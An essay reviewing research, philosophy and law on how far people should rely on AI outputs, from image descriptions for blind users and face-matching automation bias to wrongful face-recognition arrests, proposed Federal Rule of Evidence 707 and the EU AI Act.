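Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out unreliable claims in AI descriptions of nine difficult pictures, including one of a medication and one of a graph on a screen. Each participant got a single description for three of the pictures, a list of nine descriptions (three from each of three models) for another three, and a summary of where nine such descriptions agreed and disagreed for the remaining three.

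Participants flagged 0.53 claims per picture with a single description, 2.24 with the list and 2.62 with the summary. Most of the flagged claims were false or went beyond what the picture showed. Some of the increase may have come simply from nine descriptions containing more mistakes than one. But apps normally give a single description, and people who were looking for errors found very few in it.

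Before the test, the participants rated the reliability of AI descriptions in general at 4.56 out of 7. They then gave individual descriptions of these difficult pictures an average rating of 5.78. They seem to have become less cautious when judging a particular description.

When participants did doubt a single description, it was usually because the description lacked detail (13 of 24 flags) or, less often, because its wording sounded unsure (5). People often judge witnesses the same way, but a model can invent details as fluently as it reports real ones. The mistakes most likely to go unnoticed are therefore specific and plausible. Chen and colleagues mention "6mg" read as "8mg" and a cleaning product described as shampoo. Implausible mistakes, such as an accordion in a kitchen, are easier to catch. If the description of a medicine leaves out a warning label, the user may have nothing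 to question.

In daily life, blind users check what an AI reports by retaking the photo from another angle, running it through a second app, feeling or smelling the object, or, when a mistake would be serious, asking a sighted person. Retaking the photo is like repeating a measurement, while using a second app is more like finding a second witness. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) notes that some users nonetheless treat AI as more authoritative than it is. It also describes ImageExplorer, a system that let blind people explore a picture by touch, in layers. Its users became more sceptical of AI errors than they did with captions.

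People use these tools even when they are sceptical of them. In a diary study, *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), blind and low-vision users rated their trust at an average of 3.75 out of 5 across 48 diary entries. One participant "never fully trusted the app" but used it anyway. For older captioning tools, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) gives an average trust rating of 2.43 out of 4. The scales differ, but trust seems to have risen as the tools improved.

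In 2017, Haley MacLeod and three colleagues studied how much blind people trust computer-generated captions on social media. Participants trusted them heavily. When a caption didn't fit its post, they tended to imagine details that would reconcile the two. Wording that stressed the chance of error made them more likely to conclude that the caption was wrong. People also try to make sense of a friend's odd remark, but few would do the same for a thermometer that read 60°C in a cool room.

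### A verdict beside two faces

Sighted people can compare a system's report with what they see, so experiments can measure how much the report changes their judgments. In a face-matching task, people decide whether two photographs show the same person. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 people judge 78 pairs, each shown for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, read the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The researchers told them, correctly, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

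People's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% with the system's help. They would have scored 92.3% if they had always copied the system. But on pairs the system got wrong, accuracy fell between their first and final answers, by about 31% of its starting value when they had ten seconds to look and about 45% when they had two or five seconds.

The participants weighed the system's verdict against their own impression. They switched to its answer on about 30% of trials when they had called their first answer a guess, but on only about 7% when they had called it definite. These rates were much the same whether the system was right or wrong. People treat a second opinion this way, which is reasonable if their confidence is a good guide to their accuracy. Here confidence was a poor guide, since "definite" first answers were right only 73.9% of the time. If the participants' errors were independent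 of the system's, the system would be right in about 81% of its disagreements with a "definite" answer.

They might have done better by treating the system as an instrument with a known error rate. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested whether being given an accuracy figure affects people at all, in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. In their first experiment, 94 participants recruited from universities judged 192 pairs of faces. One algorithm, right about 93% of the time, supplied all the verdicts. The researchers told participants that it was 95% accurate for some pairs and 70% accurate for others, and gave no figure for a third set. Participants' scores didn't differ significantly between the three sets.

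People's experience with a system seems to affect their reliance on it more than a stated accuracy figure does. Kokje and colleagues describe earlier research in which people relied more on the better of two systems without being told how accurate either was. But seeing a system get things right can also make people careless. In another study they describe, participants who first saw only correct verdicts and received feedback on their own performance later relied on the system more and made more mistakes when it was wrong.

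In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested whether it matters if a verdict comes from a computer or a human. They recruited 376 volunteers and analysed the answers of 343. The volunteers rated on paper how sure they were that each of 12 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some saw no verdict. Others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, and the researchers told one group that these labels came from a computer and another that they came from a human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of the people in these groups and "different people" for the other half, so the labels gave no real information about whether the faces matched.

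The analysis separates how well people tell faces apart from how readily they say "same":

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of same-person pairs that people call "same", and F is the share of different-person pairs that they call "same". z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A higher d′ means people distinguish the two kinds of pair better, and a higher c means they require more resemblance before they say "same".

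When the label was "same", people correctly judged 72% of matching pairs of faces to be the same person and wrongly judged 25% of non-matching pairs to be the same. When the label was "different", those rates fell to 66% and 17%. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.24 with "same" and 1.38 with "different", a difference that could easily be chance, while the response criterion (c) rose from 0.05 to 0.27. The label changed how much resemblance people required before they answered "same", without clearly changing how well they told the faces apart.

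The label "same" raised F by almost the same amount whether people attributed it to a computer (8.7 percentage points) or to a human (8.3). Yet 18% of those asked said they didn't trust other people to identify someone, while 8% said this about computers. People's behaviour on this task gives no sign that they treated an instrument's output differently from a person's word.

### Scans that doctors can read for themselves

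Most of the people in the face-matching studies had no special training, but a machine's wrong suggestions can also mislead doctors trained to read scans. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own contrary evidence, or to stop checking.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. In some cases, the software had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated such cases unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was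 right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 among students.

Both studies followed a 2023 experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, after being shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. How vulnerable experts are may therefore depend on the task, and the aneurysm study had too few readers to show that experience removes the risk.

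*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons trainee radiologists gave for revising a reading after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the rating, their reasons were split fairly evenly between the AI drawing attention to something they had missed, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, they mostly cited trust in the AI.

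A doctor may look where the AI points and then see the finding for herself, in which case the AI works like the outline around a pedestrian. She may also accept the AI's judgement without confirming it by looking. The same display can support both seeing and deferring, and researchers who count only changed answers can't distinguish between them.

Doctors also don't always act on what they think an image shows. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees chose both a BI-RADS category and a plan for the patient. When the AI estimate was misleading but they chose the right category, they still changed the plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases.

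### "85%" and "I'm not sure"

A display can express a level of confidence in words or as a number. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *When Should I Trust This?*, a study of 5,151 American adults. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a medicine dose. Some answers had no indicator of reliability. Others had a label for high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or sources combined with a sentence suggesting a level of confidence.

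The form of the confidence indicator made little difference. People trusted answers with a simple confidence label slightly more than answers with a percentage. Across all the indicators, they rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 on average, and low-confidence answers 3.62. If people had read 85% and 30% as chances of being right, the gap should have been much wider. Differences between the indicators disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

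Interviews with eight AI users suggest why. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, others the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings in the same conversation. One took high confidence as a sign of effort, as she might with a conscientious colleague: "I know, okay, you double-checked, you verified." The woman on the path could easily misread "angry 0.71" in the same way.

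First-person wording can have much larger effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time, and "I know it's" every time. These results don't conflict with those of Warren and colleagues, who asked people to rate a complete answer whose content they could also judge, not to choose whether to rely on it. They show that people readily respond to how confident an answer sounds, whether or not the system's accuracy matches it.

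Hedging helps only if it makes people more cautious about wrong answers than about right ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports research in which hedging made people less likely to accept answers but no more accurate. Another study in the same review found that people accepted recommendations with high confidence scores more often than those with low ones, but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A wearer who sees "possibly a chanterelle" gains little from the warning if she knows less about mushrooms than the classifier does. She would need a way to find out more, such as a photograph of the mushroom's underside or a mycologist's phone number.

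A confident tone can also make people less critical. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a picture of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers varied how confident the reasoning sounded and planted errors in most of the explanations. People reported an error 50.4% of the time when the reasoning was hedged and 40.5% when it sounded confident. Their stated trust barely changed, at 2.56 and 2.70 out of 7, so a company that surveyed its customers about trust could easily miss the effect.

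These experiments concern written answers, mostly about general knowledge or moral questions. None compared a voice in the ear with a number in the lens, so they can't establish that a spoken "he's angry" carries more of a speaker's authority than "angry 0.71" does, though that would be reasonable to expect.

### Reasons on display

Many vision-language models can show a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (November 2026) argue that showing users these steps encourages too much deference. They ran no experiment of their own. They argue that steps such as "I initially assumed this, but on reflection..." make a system look like something that thinks, and so like something that could make a judgement on a person's behalf. In their view, people then defer to the system if they also believe it knows more than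 they do.

Lack and colleagues contrast such systems with clocks, maps and measuring instruments, which people trust because of their design, calibration and record in use. If a coffee machine starts on time only half the mornings, its owner soon learns not to count on it. With an AI that gives fluent reasons, people may rely on those reasons instead of learning from its record. In one clinical study they cite, an AI's explanation contradicted known medical facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". A doctor might say this about a senior colleague, but would be more likely to have a thermometer repaired if its readings seemed wrong.

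Some people recommend actively discouraging users from asking models to explain their outputs. One recent experiment gives reason to doubt that explanations always increase deference. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation with no explanation in a study of about 208 people. The groups differed little in confidence or in how much they said they relied on the AI. On a scale from 10 to 50, reliance averaged 33.4 and 33.9 with explanations and 32.0 without. Reliance was self-reported, so participants may have behaved differently.

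People can also check the reasons a system gives. In Park and colleagues' study, participants noticed 69.0% of planted contradictions and 66.3% of invented details, but only 39.4% of missing steps, which were the most common fault in models' own explanations. They also wrongly reported an error in 15.5% of sound explanations. People who overlooked an error then trusted the system about as much as people who had read a sound explanation.

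A blanket ban on reasons would therefore remove some useful clues along with the misleading ones. If an app identifies a mushroom as a chanterelle and gives the ridges under the cap as its reason, a forager can turn the mushroom over and look. Three more paragraphs about how thorough its analysis was would give her nothing more to check. Designers should prefer short reasons that refer to features the user can examine, and should state what the camera didn't record, because people are bad at noticing what a description leaves out.

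### Trust as not asking

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of trust fits much of this behaviour. Baier's kind of trust applies only to people, but Nguyen argues that another important kind is an unquestioning attitude, in which we rely on something and set aside the question of whether it will do its job. A climber who trusts her rope may have inspected it carefully beforehand, but while climbing she thinks about the next hold and doesn't keep asking whether the rope will break.

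We can take this attitude to people, ropes, the ground, our own memories and our phones. In Nguyen's view, limited creatures like us need it to act, because we can't keep every question open. It also explains why we can feel betrayed when a trusted object fails, since we had made that object part of how we think and act, much as we rely on our own limbs.

On this account, the participant who "never fully trusted the app" relied on it without trusting it. So did Hua and colleagues' participants when they weighed the system's verdict against their first answer. A wearer who walks away as soon as her glasses display "angry" comes closer to trusting them. But her failure to question the word doesn't show that she treats the glasses as a speaker, since people can be just as unquestioning about windows and thermometers. Similarly, Iizuka's test of whether someone takes an output at face value doesn't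 show whether she has stopped checking it, because a person can check a report carefully and then accept it exactly as given.

Nguyen's account describes an attitude, which may or may not be justified. Suppose a blind man never questions his app's descriptions of the tins in his cupboard, which are almost always right. The hundreds of tins he has opened might well justify the habit, even for someone who thinks he needs reasons to trust the app. He has no such record with wild mushrooms, so the same habit would be reckless there.

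Experiments on automation bias also give stronger evidence that people are influenced by a system than that they are irrational to follow it. Howard and colleagues' volunteers followed labels that were wrong half the time, but they had no way to discover this. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. A system that is wrong 30% of the time would produce such a run by luck only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), so they had some reason to trust it. However, they could still look at the mammograms, and most would have rated them correctly without help, so the system's early success didn't justify giving up their own reading of each image.

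### Designing for the way people behave

On every trial, Hua and colleagues took the seemingly sensible precaution of asking for the user's own judgement before showing the system's report. People with the system's help still did worse than the system alone. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) notes that people sometimes overrule correct face-recognition decisions even when they know the machine is generally more accurate than they are.

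Letting a formula combine the two judgements may work better. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes studies in which combining separate similarity ratings from people and algorithms was more accurate than using either alone. In one, combining a trained examiner's ratings with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy. *Unlocking the power of partnership* reports that not every such pairing helps. The method suits a police office, where someone can record a rating before seeing the machine's. It is less practical on a woodland path, and it offers little to a blind user who has no visual impression to record.

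There is little evidence for showing people bare similarity percentages. In Kokje and colleagues' third experiment, 75 people saw an algorithm's "match" or "mismatch" decision with or without a percentage. The percentage raised average accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, and it helped only when the algorithm was right. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026), 180 people studied a face and then looked for it in lists of 50 candidates, as Italian police do with their search system. Neither showing percentages nor telling people to ignore them had a significant overall effect on accuracy. But among those who viewed the faces one at a time, people told to ignore the percentages made about 47 side-by-side comparisons on average, compared with 27 when there were no percentages. Designers who don't want people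 to use a number should leave it out rather than tell people to ignore it.

For blind users, the best-supported choice is a short summary of where several descriptions disagree. Fourteen of the 15 participants in Chen and colleagues' study preferred seeing variations to a single description. The summary can't reveal a mistake that all the models make, and it led people to rate the descriptions as less reliable overall. The lower ratings were appropriate because the pictures had been chosen for their difficulty. Developers should also test the summary on easy pictures, where too much doubt could lead someone to reject a correct description of a medicine.

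The breast-imaging trainees' behaviour suggests keeping a finding separate from advice about what to do. Glasses could display "looks like a chanterelle" without adding that the mushroom is good to eat or offering a recipe. A forager would then have to decide for herself whether to cook it, and the app could prompt her at that point to check the gills.

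## Who answers for a wrong report

Suppose an app has labelled wild mushrooms accurately for years, and then the company behind it closes. The app still works, but nobody will answer for its next mistake. On a reliabilist view, users are still justified in believing the labels. Moran and Hinchman think that being told something involves an assurance, so on their view the users have lost whatever the company's assurance added.

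The app's users have a practical reason to want the company still running, even if the reliabilist is right. If a new phone processes colours differently, nobody will retest the app on poisonous species or warn users that it has got worse. Having a responsible maker is therefore some evidence that a system is still reliable. Philosophers of science disagree about whether responsibility matters beyond that.

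### Trusting the engineers, not the bridge

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that scientists can rely on AI but can't trust it as they trust their colleagues. Much research is too large for any one person to check, so team members accept work they often lack the expertise to judge. Colleagues could fake their data or skip necessary steps. They also make choices that involve values, such as how much risk of error to accept. Koskinen concludes that research teams need the kind of trust that a person can betray, supported by peer review, training and records that others can inspect.

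Earlier instruments fit this picture. When people cross a bridge, they trust the engineers and not the bridge, and a biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust someone who does. Koskinen thinks neural networks break this chain of trust. She uses Paul Humphreys's distinction between opacity that a person could remedy by learning more and "essential" opacity, which no human could remedy. If a network is essentially opaque, nobody knows everything relevant to its outputs, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for the choices that training has built into it.

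One of her examples is a small printed patch of jumbled psychedelic colours that researchers designed to confuse image classifiers. When the patch is in the picture, the classifiers label almost any scene "toaster". A scientist will probably notice if a classifier calls a seagull a toaster, but could easily miss an equally serious error that looks less silly.

Perhaps the scientist and the network together form one extended agent, as Smart suggested of Gustav and his headset, and the scientist answers for both. Koskinen doubts that this would help. Some defenders of extended agents say the human must be able to notice when something goes wrong, which this scientist often can't do. Andy Clark drops that requirement, but then the scientist's colleagues have nobody who could examine the process from outside and show them how it works.

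### A three-year-old and a radiologist

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen asks too much of responsible people. Parents don't fully understand their three-year-old's behavior, and his brain is more complex than any AI system, but they still have to answer for the damage he causes. Peters thinks developers can likewise take responsibility for a network if they can design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably. He also worries that Koskinen's standard lets companies excuse themselves by saying that nobody understands the product well enough to be responsible for it.

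The example of the child shows that people can owe compensation for something they don't understand, but not that they can vouch for it. Few parents would vouch for everything a three-year-old says. Koskinen drew this distinction in her answer to Peters. She wrote that developers are morally and sometimes legally responsible for building tools for which they can't take "informed epistemic responsibility". On her view, a company might owe money to a forager who was poisoned after relying on its app's label, even though nobody at the company could ever have vouched for that label.

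Peters's other argument, in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), is harder to answer. Peters's example is a radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to plaques in a particular region, describe her training and cite her record. She can't list everything that went on in her mind, and irrelevant features of the scan may have influenced her without her knowledge. If colleagues may trust her anyway, full transparency can't be a condition of trust. An AI system can also have a test record, and a tool can highlight the features the system responded to. Developers can check the tool by masking those features and seeing whether the system's performance drops. Peters adds that trust comes in degrees, so some remaining uncertainty should reduce trust without removing it.

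This comparison works better for the record than for the reasons. If a mycologist says a mushroom has ridges rather than gills, a colleague can dispute that, but a highlighted area contains no such claim to dispute.

In *Of opaque oracles*, Jakob Ortmann shifts responsibility to researchers, who must be trustworthy and must have established by adequate tests that an opaque system is reliable. He holds that the system itself does not need to be trusted. *Foundation models for research* (2025) similarly reserves trust for people and organisations, so that it stays clear who is responsible when a model is wrong. By contrast, Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends the view that a sound inductive basis, such as a good record, can make it appropriate to trust an AI system that nobody can explain.

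Ortmann's position seems right for reports of names and species. A wearer can't run the tests herself, so she needs people who ran them honestly and would have to answer for it if they hadn't. She doesn't need anyone who understands how the network produced "chanterelle". The position offers less support for a report of "angry", because testers have no adequate standard to test it against.

### A pin on a satellite image

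When a party in an American trial offers a machine's output as evidence, the judge has to decide whether to treat it as the product of a process or as somebody's statement, even though philosophers disagree about which it is. The other side gets different protections in each case.

The instrument route is called authentication, which requires a party to offer enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party claims it is. For a process or system, Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) calls for evidence that describes it and shows that it "produces an accurate result". Another rule lets a qualified person certify the output in writing instead of coming to court. These requirements are easy to meet, and proving that a printout came from a certain machine is different from proving that the machine was right. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a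 Texas Law Review essay based on federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026, discusses the complaint that the rule treats these two questions as one. According to an official memo, however, abolishing the rule could cause trouble for simple machine outputs that nobody disputes.

The witness route starts from the rule against hearsay. Courts generally exclude a statement made outside court if a party offers it to prove that its content is true, because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. Under the federal rules, only a person can make such a statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), border agents had arrested a man who said he was still in Mexico at the time. Prosecutors produced a Google Earth image with a pin at the coordinates an agent had recorded. The appeals court held that the pin was not hearsay if the program had placed it automatically, but would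 have been if somebody had placed and labelled it by hand.

By the same reasoning, a classifier's label "chanterelle" is not hearsay, but the name "Peter Lund" returned by a face recognition system might be. Somebody typed that name next to a photograph, and a court would have to separate that person's claim from the computer's match.

In criminal cases, the Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that this right covers laboratory analysts who certify that a substance is cocaine. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), it held that prosecutors can't avoid this requirement by having another expert tell the jury what an absent analyst reported. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, notes that lower courts disagree about whether the expert may even rely on such a report, though most seem to think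 the expert may not. But courts have generally held that when a machine produces the result by itself, there is no human statement to confront. If a laboratory replaces its analyst with software, the defendant could therefore have fewer people to question.

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, criticised this result in "Machine Testimony" (2017). Lawyers worry about hearsay because an absent speaker may have lied, spoken ambiguously, misperceived something or forgotten it. Roth argued that a machine's output can mislead a jury in comparable ways, through its design, an unclear display or a mistake in its analysis. A jury that accepts the output relies on the machine's credibility, even though nobody can put the machine under oath.

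Her remedies suit machines better than an oath would. They include access to the software before trial, disclosure of earlier outputs so the defence can check them for inconsistencies, and, in some cases, testimony from the people who designed or operated the system. She also suggested that the right of confrontation could extend to some machine sources. Her approach is useful because a court can adopt most of it without deciding whether a machine can testify.

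### The officer who pressed the button

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to some machine outputs themselves. Those standards, set by the existing Rule 702, require testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Rule 702 covers AI when an expert relies on it, but doesn't clearly cover AI output presented without an expert. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the rules, gives the example of a face-recognition result presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told the committee that prosecutors already use police officers as witnesses of this kind.

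The version published in August 2025 covered all "machine-generated evidence", including AI output, but exempted "simple scientific instruments" such as a mercury thermometer or an electronic scale.

Lawyers criticized the line from both sides. *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) took the instrument view that "AI-generated outputs do not constitute testimony" and express no human opinion. *Hearing on Proposed Amendments to Rule 609 and new Rule 707* (2026), the committee's packet of written testimony, collects several other arguments. Kaitlyn Stone, a lawyer in New Jersey, wanted courts to rarely, if ever, admit a machine opinion without a human expert who adopts it and answers questions about it. The ACLU wanted an expert in almost every case, because even an accurate technology can fail on a particular day if nobody has calibrated the device or updated the software. A trial lawyers'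 association feared that judges would start holding hearings about the time stamps on text messages. Roth advised the committee to avoid the word "opinion", since a party could escape the rule by arguing that only humans have opinions.

The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026. It now covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The accompanying note suggests that judges ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and whether someone can reproduce the output.

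The note also says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party relying on it hasn't shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert explain how the developers trained the system and show, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors. The note thus starts from Koskinen's demand for someone who understands the system, but accepts Durán's criterion of reliability as a substitute. It also borrows from the law of witnesses, suggesting that an opponent might discredit an output by pointing to inconsistent earlier ones, much as lawyers discredit a speaker who isn't in court.

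None of this is law. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the committee decided on 7 May not to advance the rule for the time being. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee above it agreed in June that the rule needed more study. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a letter from an advocacy group, mentions a symposium scheduled for October on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. As of December 2026, American judges still apply the older rules to AI evidence.

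### How a search result became an accusation in Detroit

Rule 707 would not have helped Robert Williams, because his case never went to trial. In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A security camera recorded him in poor light, wearing a baseball cap and not facing the lens. The Michigan State Police took a still from the video and searched for the face in a database that included driving licence photographs. The search returned a list of candidates that included an old licence photo of Williams. The report sent to the Detroit police carried a warning that it was an investigative lead and not grounds for an arrest.

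The police then put his photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She had not seen the theft, only the same video, and she picked Williams. The police used her identification to obtain a warrant. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning he put the picture of the thief next to his own face to show that they were different men. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

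The search supported the claim that this photograph resembled the still more than most others in the database did. At the line-up, the contractor had no memory of the thief and was comparing pictures that a computer had already found to be similar, so her choice was not the separate witness identification it seemed to be.

Even a real eyewitness gives weaker evidence when the suspect is in the line-up because a search found that he looks like the thief. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 70% of the time. If the police suspect an innocent man for reasons unrelated to his looks, she might pick him only 10% of the time, so her choice multiplies the odds of guilt by 70/10 = 7. If the search led them to him, she might pick him 60% of the time, so her choice multiplies the odds by only 70/60, or about 1.2. An officer who treats her choice as strong independent confirmation is largely counting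 the resemblance twice.

Williams sued, and the June 2024 settlement addresses this step. Detroit police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face-recognition result, or put anyone in a photo line-up without first having independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime. Officers receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. The department also agreed to review cases since 2017 in which it had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years. The city paid Williams $300,000.

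These limits let the police use a search as a tip. But they apply only in Detroit, and somebody still has to judge whether the other evidence is independent.

### Two arrests in 2025

In February 2025 a woman in Manhattan told the police that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. Officers ran a face search on a grainy security-camera image, and one of the results was Trevis Williams, who is not related to Robert. The woman picked him from a photo line-up, and the police arrested him in April. She had described a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall and about 160 pounds. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed about 230 pounds, and his phone's location data placed him about 12 miles from the scene. He spent more than two days in custody, and prosecutors dropped the charge in July.

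This witness had at least seen the man in person, which made her a better witness than the contractor in Detroit. But a photograph of a face doesn't show a person's height, so the line-up couldn't reveal the most obvious mismatch. The police needed only to compare the suspect with her original description to find it.

Detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a false military identity card to withdraw money from banks. A facial recognition search led them to Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, and a detective decided from her licence photo and social media pictures that she was the woman in the bank's footage. US marshals arrested her in July 2025. She spent more than five months in custody before records showing that she was in Tennessee when the money was withdrawn led to her release.

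Defenders of face recognition can rightly point out that eyewitnesses sent innocent people to prison long before computers could search for faces, and that searches also help find guilty people. The few known errors aren't enough to calculate an error rate. Other errors may go undiscovered, because a defendant who never learns that an investigation began with a face search has little chance of showing that the search went wrong.

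These cases also show that trial rules can do little by themselves. The Federal Rules of Evidence, apart from those on privilege, don't apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant, and most criminal cases end without a trial. A person may lose a job or spend months in jail before anyone argues over whether an output is admissible.

### What the European Union forbids and requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems before they harm anyone, and it has different rules for inferring emotions than for identifying people. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lawmakers cited the limited reliability of such systems, differences in how people express emotions across cultures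 and situations, and the power that employers and schools have over the people they would be watching.

The Act distinguishes an inferred emotion from a visible expression or a physical state such as pain or tiredness. Software that only detects a smile or a frown falls outside the ban unless somebody uses it to infer what the person feels. A manager whose glasses displayed "angry" during a staff meeting would violate the ban. The woman on the woodland path would not, because the ban covers only workplaces and education, and the Act's duties for users don't apply to purely personal activities. A shop could use emotion recognition on its customers, but it must tell them.

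The Act allows many uses of face identification but classes them as high-risk. When a system identifies people at a distance by searching a database, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. National or EU law can exempt the police and border authorities where lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate. The requirement does not cover a passport gate that only confirms that a traveller is who she claims to be. When the police search recorded footage for a suspect, they may not rely on the system's output alone for a decision that harms a person's legal position.

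Makers of high-risk systems must ensure appropriate accuracy and state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Identification systems must log when someone used them, which database they searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result.

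The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as face identification. The two-person rule and the duties on accuracy and oversight therefore don't apply yet, though the ban on inferring emotions at work is already in force.

The two-person rule would be stronger if it specified what the checkers should look at. In Detroit, an examiner, a detective and a contractor all had the chance to compare the faces, and none stopped the mistake. Experiments on face matching show that a system's answer sways the people who check it. Two officers who look at the same pair of pictures may repeat the error, but one officer who compares the suspect's height with the witness's description, or asks for his phone records, may find it. Checkers should have to record at least one piece of evidence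 that doesn't depend on how the face looks.

### What each kind of oversight would catch

If AI reports are readings, the natural controls are testing, certification and logs. If they are more like statements, people need ways to question them, a right to know about them, and someone to hold liable. The wrongful arrests show roughly which mistakes each approach would catch.

Only testing is likely to reveal that an algorithm confuses older women from one country far more often than young men from another, or that an update has made it worse on dim images. A defendant sees only one result, and a single wrong match doesn't reveal a pattern. Testing can also catch problems before anyone gets hurt. Users can question a product's results, but a certifier can refuse to approve a product that claims to detect anger if its maker can't produce a valid standard of anger.

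Testing would not have cleared Trevis Williams, though. A search system looks for similar faces, so it can perform as certified and still return an innocent man who looks like the offender. The errors that led to his arrest came afterwards, when people ignored his height and treated a resemblance as an identification. A lawyer could have exposed those errors with two or three questions. Questioning could also expose a wrong name in the file, which a certifier who tests the algorithm on clean data will never see.

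People can't question a face search they don't know about, so police and prosecutors should have to disclose every search to the defence, with the original image, the full list of candidates and the scores. A list on which several other people score about as high as the defendant would help a defence lawyer far more than the system's average accuracy. In Lipps's case, questions about the search would have come too late unless somebody had asked them before the arrest.

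Some mistakes never produce a complaint. If a camera marks a job applicant as "nervous", the applicant may never hear from the employer again. Regulators can find such errors by testing systems on cases with known answers and by inspecting samples of logs.

Liability gives makers a reason to look for errors, though it doesn't catch any in advance. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, count software as a product. Someone poisoned because of a defective app can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless, and a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. But a company may respond by adding warnings instead of improving its labels. Courts can discourage this by looking at how the company expected people to use the product. If its advertisements for the glasses showed a forager filling a basket, a warning in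 the manual not to rely on the species labels should count for little.

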